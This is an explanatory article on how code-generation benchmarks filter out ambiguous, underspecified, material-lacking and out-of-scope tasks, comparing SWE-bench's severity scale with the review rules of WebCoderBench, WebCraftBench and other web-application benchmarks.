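# Filtering code-generation benchmark tasks for ambiguity, missing materials and out-of-scope targets

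## What a benchmark task needs, and what makes a score valid

A code-generation benchmark is a fixed set of programming tasks with a method of grading the results. Researchers and companies use it to compare how well large language models write software. These models produce text and code in reply to written instructions, and many now work as agents that can open files, run commands and correct their own mistakes before submitting a result. Code generation is the most common subject of code-related benchmarks. *How Should We Build A Benchmark?* (Cao, Chan and colleagues, 2025) reviewed 274 such benchmarks and counted 99 devoted to it.

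Companies quote benchmark scores when they release a new model. In October 2026, Berndt, Ralph and colleagues found nine coding benchmarks in the evaluation reports for Claude Opus 5.5, GPT-6 Astra and Gemini 4 Argon (*Construct Validity of Coding Benchmarks for LLM-based Agentic Coding Tools*, 2026). Eight had enough documentation for their metrics to be analysed, and seven of those use a pass rate, the proportion of solutions that meet the benchmark's acceptance criteria.

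Some benchmark builders write their tasks from scratch. Others collect real user requests or bug reports from software projects, then discard many of them because the request is unclear, refers to a missing image, or needs a device the benchmark cannot run. Filtering means removing candidate tasks by stated rules before anyone computes a score.

### The parts of a task

A task consists of a request, the materials supplied with it, an environment and a grader. The request is the text the model reads. The materials can include images, data files or existing code. The environment is the machine that runs the code, including its installed languages and tools. The grader determines success, and may be hidden tests, a checklist that another model applies, or the votes of human judges.

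Suppose a bakery owner writes, "Make a page where customers can order a birthday cake and choose a pickup day." The benchmark supplies no other material, opens the result in a desktop browser, and grades it with a script that places an order. The owner leaves the colours, layout and number of pages to the developer, which is fine as long as the script can place its order on any reasonable version of the page. Such a request is open-ended, meaning that it allows many acceptable results and the grader can accept all of them.

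If the script also tries to order a cake for tomorrow and passes only pages that refuse the order, the task becomes underspecified, even though the request has not changed. The bakery needs two days' notice, but the owner never mentioned it, and a competent developer could not infer it from the request. Underspecification therefore depends on both the request and the grader, so a reviewer who reads only the requests will miss some cases.

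Small changes to the request produce the other two defects. If the owner adds "use the price list I attached" but the builder collected the text without the attachment, the task has missing material. A model can only make up the prices, so a strict grader will fail every model and a lenient one will reward made-up prices. If the owner asks for an iPhone app, the target is out of scope for a benchmark that has only a desktop browser. The request may be clear and complete, and a developer could fulfil it, but the benchmark cannot run the app. The same request would make a sound task in a benchmark with a phone simulator.

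Wang, Bianchi and colleagues (2026), in *Automated Benchmark Auditing for AI Agents and Large Language Models*, sort flaws along similar lines, into instruction, environment and evaluation. In one example, a prompt tells the agent to inspect a project's history with git, but the environment doesn't have git. In another, a test fails a correct program because its output lacks a final line break. Screening the request would not reveal the second flaw, because the request and everything supplied with it are fine.

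All these are flawed tasks, meaning tasks whose result does not show whether the model did what the user asked. A flawed task can also give a model credit it did not earn. *Establishing Best Practices for Building Rigorous Agentic Benchmarks* (Zhu, Jin and colleagues, 2025) divides validity into task validity (an agent can solve the task if and only if it has the ability in question) and outcome validity (a positive grade means the agent succeeded). One of its examples is τ-bench, a benchmark of customer-service work. Some of the airline tasks in τ-bench are deliberately impossible, such as changing a non-refundable ticket, and the agent should recognise this and decline. The grader accepted an empty reply as a correct refusal, so an agent that did nothing scored 38%.

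### Hidden tests from GitHub: SWE-bench

The best-known source of real tasks is GitHub, where developers store and discuss code. Users report bugs or request features by opening issues. A developer can then propose a code change in a pull request, which the project's maintainers merge if they approve it. Jimenez, Yang and colleagues (2023) built *SWE-bench* from these records. They gathered about 90,000 pull requests from 12 popular Python projects and kept the merged ones that resolved an issue and also changed the project's test files. They then ran those tests before and after applying the rest of the change, and kept a task only if at least one test went from failing to passing and nothing crashed during installation or running. These filters left 2,294 tasks, about 2.5% of the pull requests, but did not check whether a reader could understand the issue.

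The model receives the text of the issue, which averages 195 words, and the code as it stood before the developer's change, which averages 438,000 lines. It returns a patch, a file listing the lines to change. The grader applies the patch and runs two groups of tests, neither of which the model sees. The fail-to-pass tests failed before the developer's change and passed after it, and they check that the patch resolves the issue. The pass-to-pass tests passed both before and after, and they check that the patch has not broken anything that used to work; the median task has 51 of them. The patch must pass both groups. The developer's own change, called the gold patch, is the reference solution.

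One weakness of this design is that hidden tests can require details the model isn't given. OpenAI's *Introducing SWE-bench Verified* (2024) gives an example from scikit-learn, a machine-learning library. The issue reports that a function ignores its "copy" setting and ends by asking "Is there anything I am missing?" The hidden test passes only if the function issues a deprecation warning in one exact wording, including the version numbers in which the setting became obsolete and would disappear. The developers had agreed on that wording in the pull request discussion, which the model does not receive. The design works well for a task from the algebra library SymPy, where the issue quotes an expression that crashes a function and the hidden test checks that the function now handles that expression.

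Gorinova, Shaposhnikov and colleagues (2026) argue in *Position* that grading against a single reference solution is fair only when the task is specified so tightly that the model has no real choice but to make the same implementation decisions. GitHub material often falls short of this. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations*, an audit of SWE-bench Pro, a later and harder benchmark of the same type, explains that people wrote the issues and pull requests to work with one another, often over long exchanges, and that developers wrote the tests to check one particular change. The audit also separates true underspecification from vagueness that a developer could clear up by reading nearby code. A short issue is not necessarily underspecified, since the model also receives the codebase in this kind of benchmark.

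### Checklists, model judges and votes: web-app benchmarks

Requests for whole web applications rarely come with a reference solution. *WebCraftBench* (Liu, Zou and colleagues, 2026) uses 369 requests drawn from real traffic on a company's internal system. Half are at most 105 characters long, and annotators judged that 63.4% were not fully specified. Many different applications could satisfy such a request, and tests written for one would wrongly fail the others.

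A builder can instead ask people. On Code Arena, a public leaderboard, human judges choose the better of two applications that different models made for the same request. This measures preference directly, but it is expensive to repeat for every new model. The common substitute is to have a model judge the application against a checklist of observable properties. In *WebCoderBench* (Liu, Fu and colleagues, 2026), the checklist for a Pomodoro timer, a countdown clock for dividing work into intervals, includes setting, starting, pausing and resetting the timer and playing a sound at the end. It doesn't specify how the buttons should look or where they should go.

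The judge needs evidence that the application works. The Tencent Hunyuan Team's *ArtifactsBench* (2025) runs each application in a browser and takes one screenshot before, one during and one after a scripted interaction. A model that can read images then receives the screenshots, the request, the full answer and a ten-item checklist, and scores each item on a ten-point scale. The resulting ranking of models agreed 94.4% with the ranking from human votes on WebDev Arena. In WebCraftBench, an agent explores the application as a software tester would, for up to 100 steps and without seeing the checklist of criteria. A separate judging agent then searches the recorded evidence and marks each criterion as implemented or not. Its verdicts matched human preferences in 85.3% of 197 paired comparisons.

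Agreement at that level supports comparisons between models more than it supports any single verdict. When a judge has to operate an application, a failed check may also mean that the judge did not find the button, not that the feature is absent. Ordinary tests do not have this source of error.

A checklist, like a hidden test, can make a task underspecified by requiring something the user never asked for. *EvoWeb* (2026) is a benchmark in which a web application grows through ten successive requests. Before release, it discarded any sequence with unresolved faults, including tests that required behaviour absent from the requests, and kept 32 of 40 sequences. ArtifactsBench also removed underspecified items, but it preferred prompts with several acceptable results, provided a judge could check them. A filter that rejects every open-ended request would remove those prompts too.

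### Validity and its two threats

Even if every task has a sound grader, someone still has to decide what the total score means. Benchmark builders can borrow from psychological testing, where researchers have long had to measure things they cannot observe, such as personality, which they call constructs. *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations* (2026) applies the term to language models' abilities, which, unlike a person's height, cannot be measured directly.

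Validity is how well evidence supports the meaning people give to a score. Messick (1995) argues in *Validity of Psychological Assessment* that it is a property of that meaning, not of the test itself. The same pass rate may be good evidence that a model can fix well-described Python bugs but poor evidence that it can build the software a bakery owner wants. Benchmark builders therefore have to state the intended meaning before anyone can assess validity, and many do not. Only two of the eight benchmarks that Berndt and colleagues analysed explicitly named the ability they were meant to measure.

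Messick describes two major threats. One, construct-irrelevant variance, occurs when scores differ for reasons unrelated to the ability being tested. It can make a test too hard, as when a science exam requires so much reading that weak readers fail questions whose science they know. The bakery's unannounced two-day rule is this kind of difficulty. It can also make a test too easy, as when a pupil already knows the passage in a reading test. Language models have a similar problem, which screening requests for clarity does not fix. According to OpenAI's *Why we no longer evaluate SWE-bench Verified*, the company stopped reporting scores on that human-screened subset of SWE-bench because they increasingly reflected how much a model had been exposed to the benchmark during training.

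A task that no model can pass lowers every score by the same amount without changing the models' ranking. The ranking can change when some models guess or remember a hidden requirement and others do not.

Construct under-representation means that the tasks cover too little of the ability the benchmark is meant to measure. A benchmark in which models write code to pass tests gives evidence about implementation, but Berndt and colleagues point out that it does not establish that the models can understand requirements, design a system or review someone else's code. Coverage of programming languages can also be thin. In the survey by Cao and colleagues, 58% of the benchmarks involve Python, while 31 languages appear in one benchmark each.

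Advice on building benchmarks addresses both threats, usually as separate items. *Measuring what Matters* (Bean, Kearns et al., 2025), a review of 445 language-model benchmarks, recommends measuring the intended phenomenon and nothing else, and making the tasks representative. It treats a benchmark's tasks as a sample from a much larger set of possible tasks. For a benchmark built from user requests, that larger set is the target population, the real requests to which people will want to apply the score. Filtering is one way of drawing the sample. Of the reviewed benchmarks, 46.2% selected at least some items from a larger pool by stated rules, while 17.1% used random sampling.

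The two recommendations can conflict, because filtering that reduces construct-irrelevant variance can also increase under-representation. Removing unclear requests takes out variance unrelated to coding, but those requests probably come more often from people who do not program. Requests with attachments probably come more often from people who already have a design or a data file to work from. Each filtering rule may therefore make the remaining tasks cleaner but less like the requests that arrive in practice. Gorinova and colleagues make this complaint about SWE-bench, whose tasks all start from a clearly filed issue and end in a cleanly merged patch.

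How serious this is depends on what counts as irrelevant, which Messick calls a tricky and contentious question. His example is skill in explaining mathematics, which contaminates a test of mathematical knowledge but belongs in a test of the broader ability he calls mathematical power. Vague requests raise the same problem. They add noise to a benchmark meant to show that a model writes correct code from a clear description, so the builder should remove them. But working out what a vague request means is part of serving ordinary users well, and a benchmark meant to measure that has to include some. Under either claim, a requirement in the grader that the model could not have guessed is noise.

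### The two filtering errors

Whatever a benchmark claims to measure, people or models have to apply the filtering rules to each candidate task, and they will sometimes make mistakes. Keeping a flawed task leaves variation in the score that is unrelated to what the benchmark measures. Dropping a sound task loses a useful measurement, and also narrows the benchmark's coverage if the dropped tasks are of a particular kind.

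With the same reviewers, a stricter rule for combining their opinions keeps fewer flawed tasks but discards more sound ones. To build SWE-bench Verified, OpenAI had three software developers label each task and removed it if any one of them reported a severe problem. OpenAI accepted that this would discard more sound tasks so that it could be confident in the rest. WebCraftBench used a majority vote of three annotators to decide whether a request was incomprehensible, depended on unavailable materials or fell outside web applications.

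To illustrate how much the choice can matter, suppose each of the three reviewers wrongly flags 10% of sound tasks and misses 30% of flawed ones, and that they make their mistakes independently.

| Flags needed to remove a task | Sound tasks dropped | Flawed tasks kept |
|---|---|---|
| One of three | 27.1% | 2.7% |
| Two of three | 2.8% | 21.6% |
| All three | 0.1% | 65.7% |

Real reviewers' judgments are correlated, because a request that puzzles one will often puzzle the others. This shrinks the differences between the rows but doesn't change the direction of the trade-off.

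Outsiders can find a flawed task that was kept more easily than a sound task that was dropped. Anyone can examine the tasks in a public benchmark, and developers have a reason to look for flaws in the ones their models fail. But outsiders can't spot a wrongly dropped task unless the builders publish what they removed and why. OpenAI released its annotations for all the SWE-bench tasks its reviewers labelled, including the ones it left out.

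## Writing the exclusion rules: the case of WebCoderBench

A benchmark builder can work out exclusion rules from the claim a score should support. WebCoderBench, released in January 2026, is a good case because Liu and colleagues published the instructions they gave their reviewers, with examples of requests to keep and to reject. They built the benchmark to show how well language models produce the web applications people actually ask for. The requests came from users of an industrial partner's online language-model service.

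Because the score is meant to describe how well models serve real users, the builders cannot discard a request merely for being short, chatty or loosely worded. However, they graded the results with checklists as well as general measures of quality, and nobody can write a checklist without knowing what the user wanted. They also restricted the applications to native HTML (HTML, CSS and JavaScript without frameworks such as React), mainly so that they could analyse every model's code in the same way. This narrows what the score covers, so they must exclude requests that need anything else, even when perfectly clear.

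### From a week of traffic to 1,572 tasks

Liu and colleagues drew 5,000 requests at random from one week of user data that had already been anonymised and filtered. They do not describe the earlier filter, and the requests it let through may differ from what people typed.

Some requests ran over several messages. After seeing a first version of an application, a user may reply "fix the menu" or "continue". Such replies depend on one particular model's output, so they can't be used on their own to test a model that starts from scratch. The builders therefore merged each conversation into a single request. Gemini 2.5 Pro wrote a draft under instructions to keep the first message, add only those later messages that asked for new functions, and leave the user's wording unchanged, including typos. Human annotators then checked the draft for lost information, repetition, invented content, paraphrase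 and unresolved contradictions.

Three experts then reviewed every request and removed the unusable ones. Finally, the team removed duplicates using MinHash, which finds texts that share much of their wording, and MiniLM, a small language model that finds texts close in meaning even when the words differ. This left 1,572 requests, or 31.4% of the sample.

After the requests had been filtered, three language models each proposed a checklist for every remaining request, and annotators merged the proposals. They deleted items that the user had not mentioned and that seemed unreasonable, but kept items that at least two of the three models rated essential. The reviewers had approved each request before its grading criteria were written, so only the annotators who edited the checklists could catch excessive requirements.

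### The four "not usable" rules

Reviewers marked a request "not usable" in any of four cases, one of which was ambiguity or logical incoherence. In one example from the guidelines, a user uploads an HTML file without saying what to do with it. In another, a user asks for an "infinite block map" in HTML without explaining further. The map could be endless terrain for a game or a diagram that grows as the user adds boxes. The user doesn't say which, and a page built for one reading would fail a checklist written for the other.

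Reviewers also removed requests that lacked essential materials. In the guidelines' example, a user wants a website to commemorate military training, with a photo wall that uses "only uploaded reference images, no external resources", but the photos are missing. The restriction rules out stock pictures, and the page would have no photo wall without pictures. Placeholder images might have been acceptable without that instruction.

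The scope rule excludes anything that is not a standard web application. Its example is a request for an interactive demo on the ESP32-S3, a small programmable chip used in electronic devices, with an ST7789V display and an FT6236U touch panel. This is the most exact request in the guidelines, and an engineer with the parts could start building from it immediately. It is excluded only because it is not for a web application. The same rule removes requests for languages or frameworks other than native HTML, CSS and JavaScript, so a request that insists on React is out of scope even though React applications run in a browser.

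The last rule excludes requests whose main functions a front-end expert cannot quickly identify. It excludes "Toilet Man" but not "Implement a Tetris game" or a request for a mini-game in the style of Bomberman.

The Tetris request is only four words long and has far less detail than the ESP32-S3 request, but almost every developer knows the game's rules: pieces fall, the player moves and rotates them, full rows disappear, and the game ends when the pile reaches the top. Three models writing checklists separately should largely agree on those points. The user has left only the colours, controls and scoring open, so the request is open-ended but not underspecified. The "Toilet Man" request also gives a name, but the reviewers knew of no functions associated with it.

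The result of this rule therefore depends partly on what the reviewers know. The person who typed "Toilet Man" may have had a particular game or character in mind, and a reviewer who recognised it might have accepted the request. The rule probably excludes requests about new, local or niche subjects more often than requests about famous arcade games. A benchmark builder could reduce this effect by letting reviewers search the web before they decide, but a model would then need to be able to search too.

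The rules on ambiguity and comprehension also overlap. A reviewer could reject the "infinite block map" under either, and in the paper's main text Liu and colleagues combine the four cases into three: incomprehensible, lacking materials, and unsuitable for native HTML. The overlap doesn't affect which requests stay, but it would affect a count of removals by rule, because two careful reviewers could file the same request under different rules.

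### What the rules left in

Annotators, with a language model's help, labelled 764 of the surviving requests clear (48.6%), 730 intermediate (46.4%) and 78 vague (5.0%). A clear request resembles a short specification, such as a contact form with three named fields, a submit button and the exact message to show afterwards. An intermediate request states the goal but leaves out most of the detail, as in "Develop a to-do list application." A vague request doesn't describe a definite function, as in the guidelines' example "Create a tool to improve my work efficiency."

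That last example is hard to reconcile with the rule that removed "Toilet Man", because an expert cannot identify the main functions from a request for an efficiency tool either. Perhaps the reviewers kept requests that they understood but that could be met in many ways, and removed those they could not interpret at all. The written rules do not make this distinction, so the 78 vague requests were kept on the reviewers' own judgment. Stricter reviewers following the same guidelines could have kept very few. The choice affects the average score, since the models scored higher on vague requests than on clear ones.

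Of the surviving requests, 1,413 are text only, 123 include images and 36 include web links. Users supplied the images as examples to follow in 95 requests and as content for the page in the other 28. The missing-materials rule did not exclude any of these 159 requests because the builders had the files and links. A benchmark that could pass only text to its models would have had to drop or convert all of them, about a tenth of the set.

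The requests range from 3 to 16,198 characters, so the builders evidently set no minimum length. The annotators labelled 724 of them colloquial and 683 technical, and sorted the rest into role-playing and analogy. Just over half are for entertainment and utility websites. These figures are consistent with the aim of preserving the way people write. But they cover only the requests that passed the filter, and without the same labels for the original 5,000, nobody can tell whether filtering changed the mix of styles and website types.

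### 3,428 removals without a breakdown

The builders removed 3,428 requests between the sample and the final set. Liu and colleagues do not report how many broke each rule or how many were duplicates. The distinction matters because the benchmark cannot use a request that breaks a rule, while a duplicate may be a perfectly good request that the set already contains.

The share of duplicates can vary widely in other web benchmarks. *Cookie-Bench* (Yang, Shen et al., 2026) removed 3.6% of its 1,000 candidate requests as duplicates. On WebDev Arena, a public site where visitors compare two models' applications, Arena found that a large share of the votes came from sample prompts on the front page. Removing the repeats cut the votes by 40.4%, from 103,096 to 61,473.

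Suppose WebCoderBench's reviewers passed a set of requests with one or the other share of duplicates. The calculation runs backwards from the 1,572 that survived:

| Assumed share of duplicates | Requests that passed review | Removed by the four rules | Share of the 5,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3.6% | 1,631 | 3,369 | 67.4% |
| 40.4% | 2,636 | 2,364 | 47.3% |

So the rules may have removed two-thirds of the sample, or somewhat less than half. Neither assumption is an estimate for WebCoderBench, whose users did not start from the same front page, and the true share could lie outside this range. The 31.4% does not show how often real users send unusable requests.

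How many requests each rule removed matters as much, because the same total could leave very different surviving sets. If most removals were requests for hardware or for other programming languages, the surviving set could still be fairly representative of people who want web pages. If most were requests with lost attachments, the set would under-represent people who work from pictures and documents, and the 7.8% of surviving requests that include images would be a poor measure of how common such requests are. If reviewers mostly rejected requests as incomprehensible, the set would over-represent people who write clearly.

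Legal constraints prevent WebCoderBench's builders from releasing the dataset, so outsiders cannot count the removals. The builders could still publish the number of removals at each step without revealing any user's words. Zhang, Yu and colleagues (2026) did roughly that in *MINIAPPBENCH* for requests from a commercial application. They report 3,234 candidates after a first clean-up, 1,521 after screening by three language models, and 1,123 after a second screening by three experts. These counts don't separate the reasons for removal either, but they show how many candidates each screening removed.

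### Merging before or after review

WebCoderBench's reviewers judged conversations after the annotators had merged them, so a request can be usable even when one of its messages is not. For example, a user might upload an HTML file with no instructions, which is unusable on its own. If the user's next message is "Add a search box to this page", the merged request is clear and includes the file it needs.

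Merging messages can also create a contradiction that the user never intended. Suppose a bakery owner asks for a single-page website, sees the result, and then asks for a separate page for wedding cakes. Each message makes sense when the owner sends it, but the merged request calls for a site with both one page and two. Under the guidelines, the annotator resolves such a conflict by keeping the later message and discarding the earlier one. If the annotator overlooks the conflict, reviewers may reject the request as incoherent.

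A second instruction, which can conflict with the first, required annotators to remove messages that only modified something, since these usually respond to a particular model's output. If the bakery owner asks for a blue order button and later writes "make it green", an annotator who sees a contradiction will keep green, while one who sees a modification will delete the message and leave the button blue. The request is clear either way, so a clarity review will not catch the mistake. A model may then earn checklist credit for a blue button the user had already asked to change.

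For Cookie-Bench, Yang and colleagues used a different order. They removed duplicates first, then had a language model judge whether each request was admissible, and merged conversations only during the final expert review. The model automatically rejected requests that had constraints that could not all be met or referred to something absent. A conversation in which the user changed their mind could therefore be rejected even though merging would have resolved the conflict. However, this order saves time because nobody merges conversations that the model has already rejected.

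Duplicates raise a similar problem. A builder who removes them first keeps one copy from each group, and if that copy later fails review, the whole group is lost. For example, two users might send the same sentence about a photo wall, but only one might attach the photos. A text comparison could keep the copy without the photos, which the missing-materials rule would then remove. WebCoderBench removed duplicates last, so it chose only among usable requests, but three experts had to read every duplicate.

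### The same rules on other traffic: WebCraftBench

Chenxu Liu, the first author of WebCoderBench, also led WebCraftBench, published in September 2026. Liu and colleagues took requests from a company's internal copy of Code Arena, then anonymised, reviewed and deduplicated them in much the same way as for WebCoderBench. They kept 369 tasks but do not give the size of the starting pool, so the retention rate is unknown.

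The two sets differ considerably in clarity:

| | WebCoderBench | WebCraftBench |
|---|---|---|
| Clear | 764 (48.6%) | 135 (36.6%) |
| Intermediate | 730 (46.4%) | 134 (36.3%) |
| Vague | 78 (5.0%) | 100 (27.1%) |
| Not fully specified (intermediate or vague) | 51.4% | 63.4% |
| With images or links | 159 (10.1%) | 0 |

Vague requests are more than five times as common in WebCraftBench than in WebCoderBench. Its users may have written differently, since annotators called 60.2% of its requests colloquial, against 46.1% in WebCoderBench. Merging could also contribute, because a request in WebCoderBench may include details from several messages, whereas every request in WebCraftBench is a single message. The annotators may also have distinguished vague requests from incomprehensible ones differently. Telling these causes apart would require the rejected requests, and neither team has released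 its data. The comparison shows that copying a set of rules does not reproduce the mix of tasks.

The rules also changed in one respect. WebCraftBench excludes requests outside the scope of web applications, but it doesn't require native HTML. Its scope rule could be wider because its software can run and inspect applications made with several common web tools, including Create React App and Next.js. A request that insists on React, which WebCoderBench excludes, would therefore fall within the scope of WebCraftBench.

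WebCraftBench is narrower in its inputs, because all 369 tasks consist only of text. Either the internal platform passed on no attachments, or the builders excluded requests with attachments along with those whose materials were missing. A WebCraftBench score therefore doesn't measure how well a model works from a user's screenshot.

### Filters in other web benchmarks

Some benchmark builders rewrite unclear requests instead of removing them or keeping them as they are. MiniAppBench tests models on building small interactive applications that a chat assistant could produce in place of a written answer. After reducing their pool to 1,123 user requests, Zhang and colleagues had a language model write variants, then rewrote both requests and variants to be explicit and self-contained. This was a reasonable choice because they wanted to measure how well models construct applications, and regarded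 interpreting unclear prompts as a separate skill. But it means the benchmark can't support claims about how models handle users' own words, especially since only 77 of its 500 tasks come directly from users and the rest are variants.

Lei, Che and colleagues (2026) faced the same problem in the part of *WebCompass* that asks models to build a site from text. They found that everyday requests led different models to build very different pages, and an automated judge could not easily tell whether an unexpected page was too clever or exactly what the user had hoped for. The researchers therefore had a language model act as a product manager and expand each underspecified request into a design document covering content, interaction and appearance. Pages built from the expanded requests are easier to grade, but the language model, rather than the user, made many of the design decisions.

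For *ArtifactsBench*, experts first rewrote the requests for clarity and completeness. The team then collected solutions from several families of models and removed requests that proved underspecified. Trying to solve a task can expose a gap that a reader may fill in without noticing. However, models trained on similar data may all make the same guess and so conceal the gap.

In Cookie-Bench, 514 requests come from real users and 486 from people who wrote them for the benchmark. Under the stated procedure, the judging model sends requests with unclear intent to experts instead of rejecting them. Yang and colleagues contradict this by listing underspecified intent among the main causes of automatic rejection for real users' requests. The totals are also puzzling. Deduplication reduced 1,000 candidates to 964, but the final set again has 1,000, including some duplicates that the builders kept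 on purpose.

Public arenas can leave the choice of requests far more to their visitors. On WebDev Arena, people submit a prompt and vote on the two results, and Arena describes no check for clarity. The site instructs every model to answer in React but does not reject requests for other frameworks. Visitors judged both results bad in 18% of votes, often because the code failed to run. Such a vote does not show whether the request was bad or only the answers were. For Code Arena, Arena analysed more than 250,000 "filtered" prompts without saying how it filtered them. One published example asks for a Chrome extension that restyles Google Drive and highlights important Gmail messages. WebCoderBench's reviewers would probably have rejected it as not being a standard web application.

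| Benchmark | Source of requests | Main grounds for removal | Treatment of unclear requests | Size |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| WebCoderBench | One week of traffic on a partner's service | Incomprehensible, missing materials, not native HTML, duplicate | Removes the incomprehensible, keeps some vague ones | 1,572 of 5,000 |
| WebCraftBench | Internal copy of Code Arena | Incomprehensible, missing materials, not a web application, duplicate | Removes the incomprehensible, keeps many vague ones | 369 |
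| *ArtifactsBench* | Showcases, code collections, case studies, screenshots | Incomplete, non-visual, trivial, non-interactive, breach of licence, duplicate | Rewrites, then removes what is still underspecified | 1,825 |
| MiniAppBench | Traffic on a commercial application | Incoherent, follow-up message, vague, static | Removes, then rewrites the rest | 500, from 1,123 user requests |
| Cookie-Bench | Real users and commissioned writers | Unsafe, private data, not front-end, cannot run, outside dependencies, contradictory | Refers to experts | 1,000 |
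| WebCompass, text-to-site part | Earlier benchmarks, user requests, showcases | Duplicate, or fails final checks | Expands into a design document | 123 |
| WebDev Arena | Live visitors | None described before voting | Leaves to voters | No fixed set |
| Code Arena | Live visitors | Not stated | Not stated | Over 250,000 prompts analysed |

Benchmarks with similar retention rates can have very different filters. MiniAppBench's two screenings kept 34.7% of 3,234 candidates, close to WebCoderBench's 31.4%. But incoherent text and follow-up messages had been removed before MiniAppBench's candidates were counted, and the screenings then rejected clear requests that involved too little interaction. WebCoderBench would have kept many of those requests, and its percentage includes an unknown number of duplicates.

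## Screening for ambiguous and incoherent requests

Whether a vague request is fair depends on what the grader checks. "Make a to-do list app" is fair if the grader checks only that a user can add, complete and delete a task. It becomes unfair if a test script looks for a button with the internal name "add-btn", which code uses to find the button, because a working app could use any name.

Builders can correct this in the request or in the grader. FrontendBench, a set of 148 web tasks, puts the required element names in the requests. This makes the tests fairer, but Wang, Sun and colleagues (2026) object in *Asuka-Bench* that real users do not write like that. For WebCompass, Lei and colleagues changed the grader instead. Their judging agent may change how it finds a button, but not what the button has to do. Anthropic's *Demystifying evals for AI agents* describes a similar fault in Terminal-Bench,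 a benchmark of command-line work. If a request doesn't say where to save a script, but the tests look in one particular place, an agent can write a correct script and still fail.

### Incoherent, open-ended and underspecified requests

WebCoderBench's guidelines cover ambiguous and incoherent requests with one rule, but the two need different treatment. A request is incoherent when no result could satisfy it, or when a reader cannot work out any goal from it. For example, a request might call for a to-do app that stores nothing and still shows yesterday's tasks after a restart. Any app will break one of those instructions, so a fairer grader cannot fix the task.

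An ambiguous request has at least two sensible readings. *ClarifyCodeBench* (Fang, Li and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a program that must output "the square of A + B". With A = 2 and B = 3, the answer is 25 if the user wants to square the sum and 7 if only A should be squared. A model that cannot ask for clarification has to commit to one reading, as *Clarity Is Not Assumed* (2026) points out. If the tests accept only 25 and nothing else in the task settles the question, the task is underspecified, and adding a single worked example to the request would fix it.

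The same short request can therefore fall into different categories:

| Request | Grader | Verdict |
|---|---|---|
| "Make a to-do list app" | Checks adding, completing and deleting a task | Open-ended and fair |
| "Make a to-do list app" | Looks for a button named "add-btn" | Underspecified |
| "Make a to-do list app and name the add button add-btn" | Looks for a button named "add-btn" | Fair, but unlike a user's request |
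| "Make a to-do list app that stores nothing and remembers my tasks after a restart" | Any | Incoherent |

### The SWE-bench severity scale

Reviewers need a way to record how serious a gap is. OpenAI's *SWE-bench Annotation Instructions*, written for the developers who screened SWE-bench, use a four-level scale. The developers had to imagine an experienced engineer who could read the issue and the whole codebase but could not ask for clarification. They were to ignore external links and the discussion below the issue, because the model would not receive them. They rated the issue text and the tests separately.

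| Level | Issue text | Tests |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | The requirements for a successful solution are clear | Accept every possible solution |
| 1 | Some details are missing, but a sensible reading exists | Accept most correct solutions but may reject unusual ones |
| 2 | The issue is vague, and success could mean different things | May reject some perfectly reasonable solutions |
| 3 | An engineer could hardly understand the task without more information | Are too narrow or too broad, or check something other than the issue |

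OpenAI treated levels 0 and 1 as minor and discarded tasks at levels 2 and 3. An issue could therefore have gaps that an engineer can sensibly fill, but it could not leave the goal itself in doubt. The instructions also distinguish between what the solution should achieve and how the engineer achieves it. An issue can leave the "how" entirely open and still be clear.

The ban on questions also affects the rating. An engineer would ordinarily handle a level 2 issue by asking the reporter what they meant. The rating means that the issue is unsuitable for a test without conversation, but the issue might work well in a benchmark that allows questions.

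OpenAI's results show why reviewers have to rate the tests as well as the issue text. OpenAI flagged a task if at least one of three ratings was severe. It flagged 38.3% of tasks for the issue text and 61.1% for the tests, and removed 68.3% for any reason, so at least 31.1% of tasks had both problems and at most 7.2% had an unclear issue with acceptable tests. At least 22.8% had an acceptable issue with unfair tests, and reviewers who read only the issues would have kept all of these tasks.

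OpenAI told annotators to study the pull request before they rated the issue. Someone who already knows the solution may see hints in the issue that a newcomer would miss. Other benchmark builders can easily avoid this problem by having reviewers rate the issue before they look at the solution.

### The exact warning in scikit-learn-14520

OpenAI uses scikit-learn-14520 as its example of level 2 for the issue text and level 3 for the tests. The task is about the ignored "copy" setting in a method of TfidfVectorizer, a tool that turns documents into numbers by weighting their words. The reporter links to the setting and to a later line where the code always uses "False".

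An engineer must first decide whether the method ignores the setting because of a bug or by design. If the behaviour needs changing, there are at least three reasonable repairs: make the method obey the setting, remove the setting, or deprecate it, which means accepting it for now while warning users that it will be removed. The maintainers chose to deprecate it.

The hidden test calls the method with "copy" switched on and passes only if the method issues a warning that begins "'copy' param is unused and has been deprecated since version 0.22" and also says that support will end in version 0.24. A patch that makes the setting work fails because it produces no warning, and one that removes the setting fails because the method no longer accepts it. Even an engineer who guesses that the maintainers want deprecation will fail if they word the warning differently, for example as "the copy setting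 has no effect and will be removed in 0.24".

An engineer cannot find the exact wording of the warning in the codebase, because the developers settled on it only later. Earlier deprecation warnings might show how the project phrases them and how long it usually waits before removing a feature, so a careful engineer might guess the version numbers.

The task is hard to repair. If the test accepted any deprecation warning, it would still fail the engineer who made the setting work. The builder could make the test fair by adding the exact message to the request, but that would give away the main decision and leave the model little to do except insert a warning.

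### What the codebase can settle

An engineer can fill other gaps by reading the code. For example, an issue might say that an export function should "raise the usual error" for an empty file. If every neighbouring function raises the same type of error, the engineer can tell which one is meant. But if half of them raise an error and half return an empty result, a test that accepts only one type of error is unfair.

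*Asking What Matters* (Vijayvargiya, Viswanathan and Neubig, 2026) defines information as missing if an agent would need "unverifiable assumptions" to produce a correct patch without it. To apply this definition, a reviewer can take each thing the tests check and look for a sentence in the request or a place in the code that would lead a developer to it. The reviewer has to search the code as it stood before the fix, since the repaired version contains the answer. OpenAI warned its annotators to look especially for function names, variable names and error messages that first appear in the gold patch.

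Vijayvargiya and colleagues read the annotators' comments on 112 SWE-bench issues rated 2 or higher to find out what information was missing. Implementation details were missing from 37% of the issues, external references from 15%, steps for reproducing the problem from 12%, and version or environment details from 3%. The remaining categories were error information and expected behaviour. Engineers can fill some of these gaps from the codebase. They can often find a version number in a configuration file, for example, or reproduce a crash by running the program. But they cannot use the code to work out a behaviour that the maintainers had not yet decided on.

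An experiment by the same researchers suggests that many omitted details are recoverable. They had GPT-5 rewrite SWE-bench Verified issues to leave out one to three kinds of information. Across 700 of these rewrites, an agent's success rate fell from 43.8% with the full issues to 23.7%. The drop is large, but the rate was still more than half the original. When the agent succeeded, it may have found the missing detail in the code, managed without it, or remembered the fix from training. A reviewer should therefore not treat every missing detail as underspecification.

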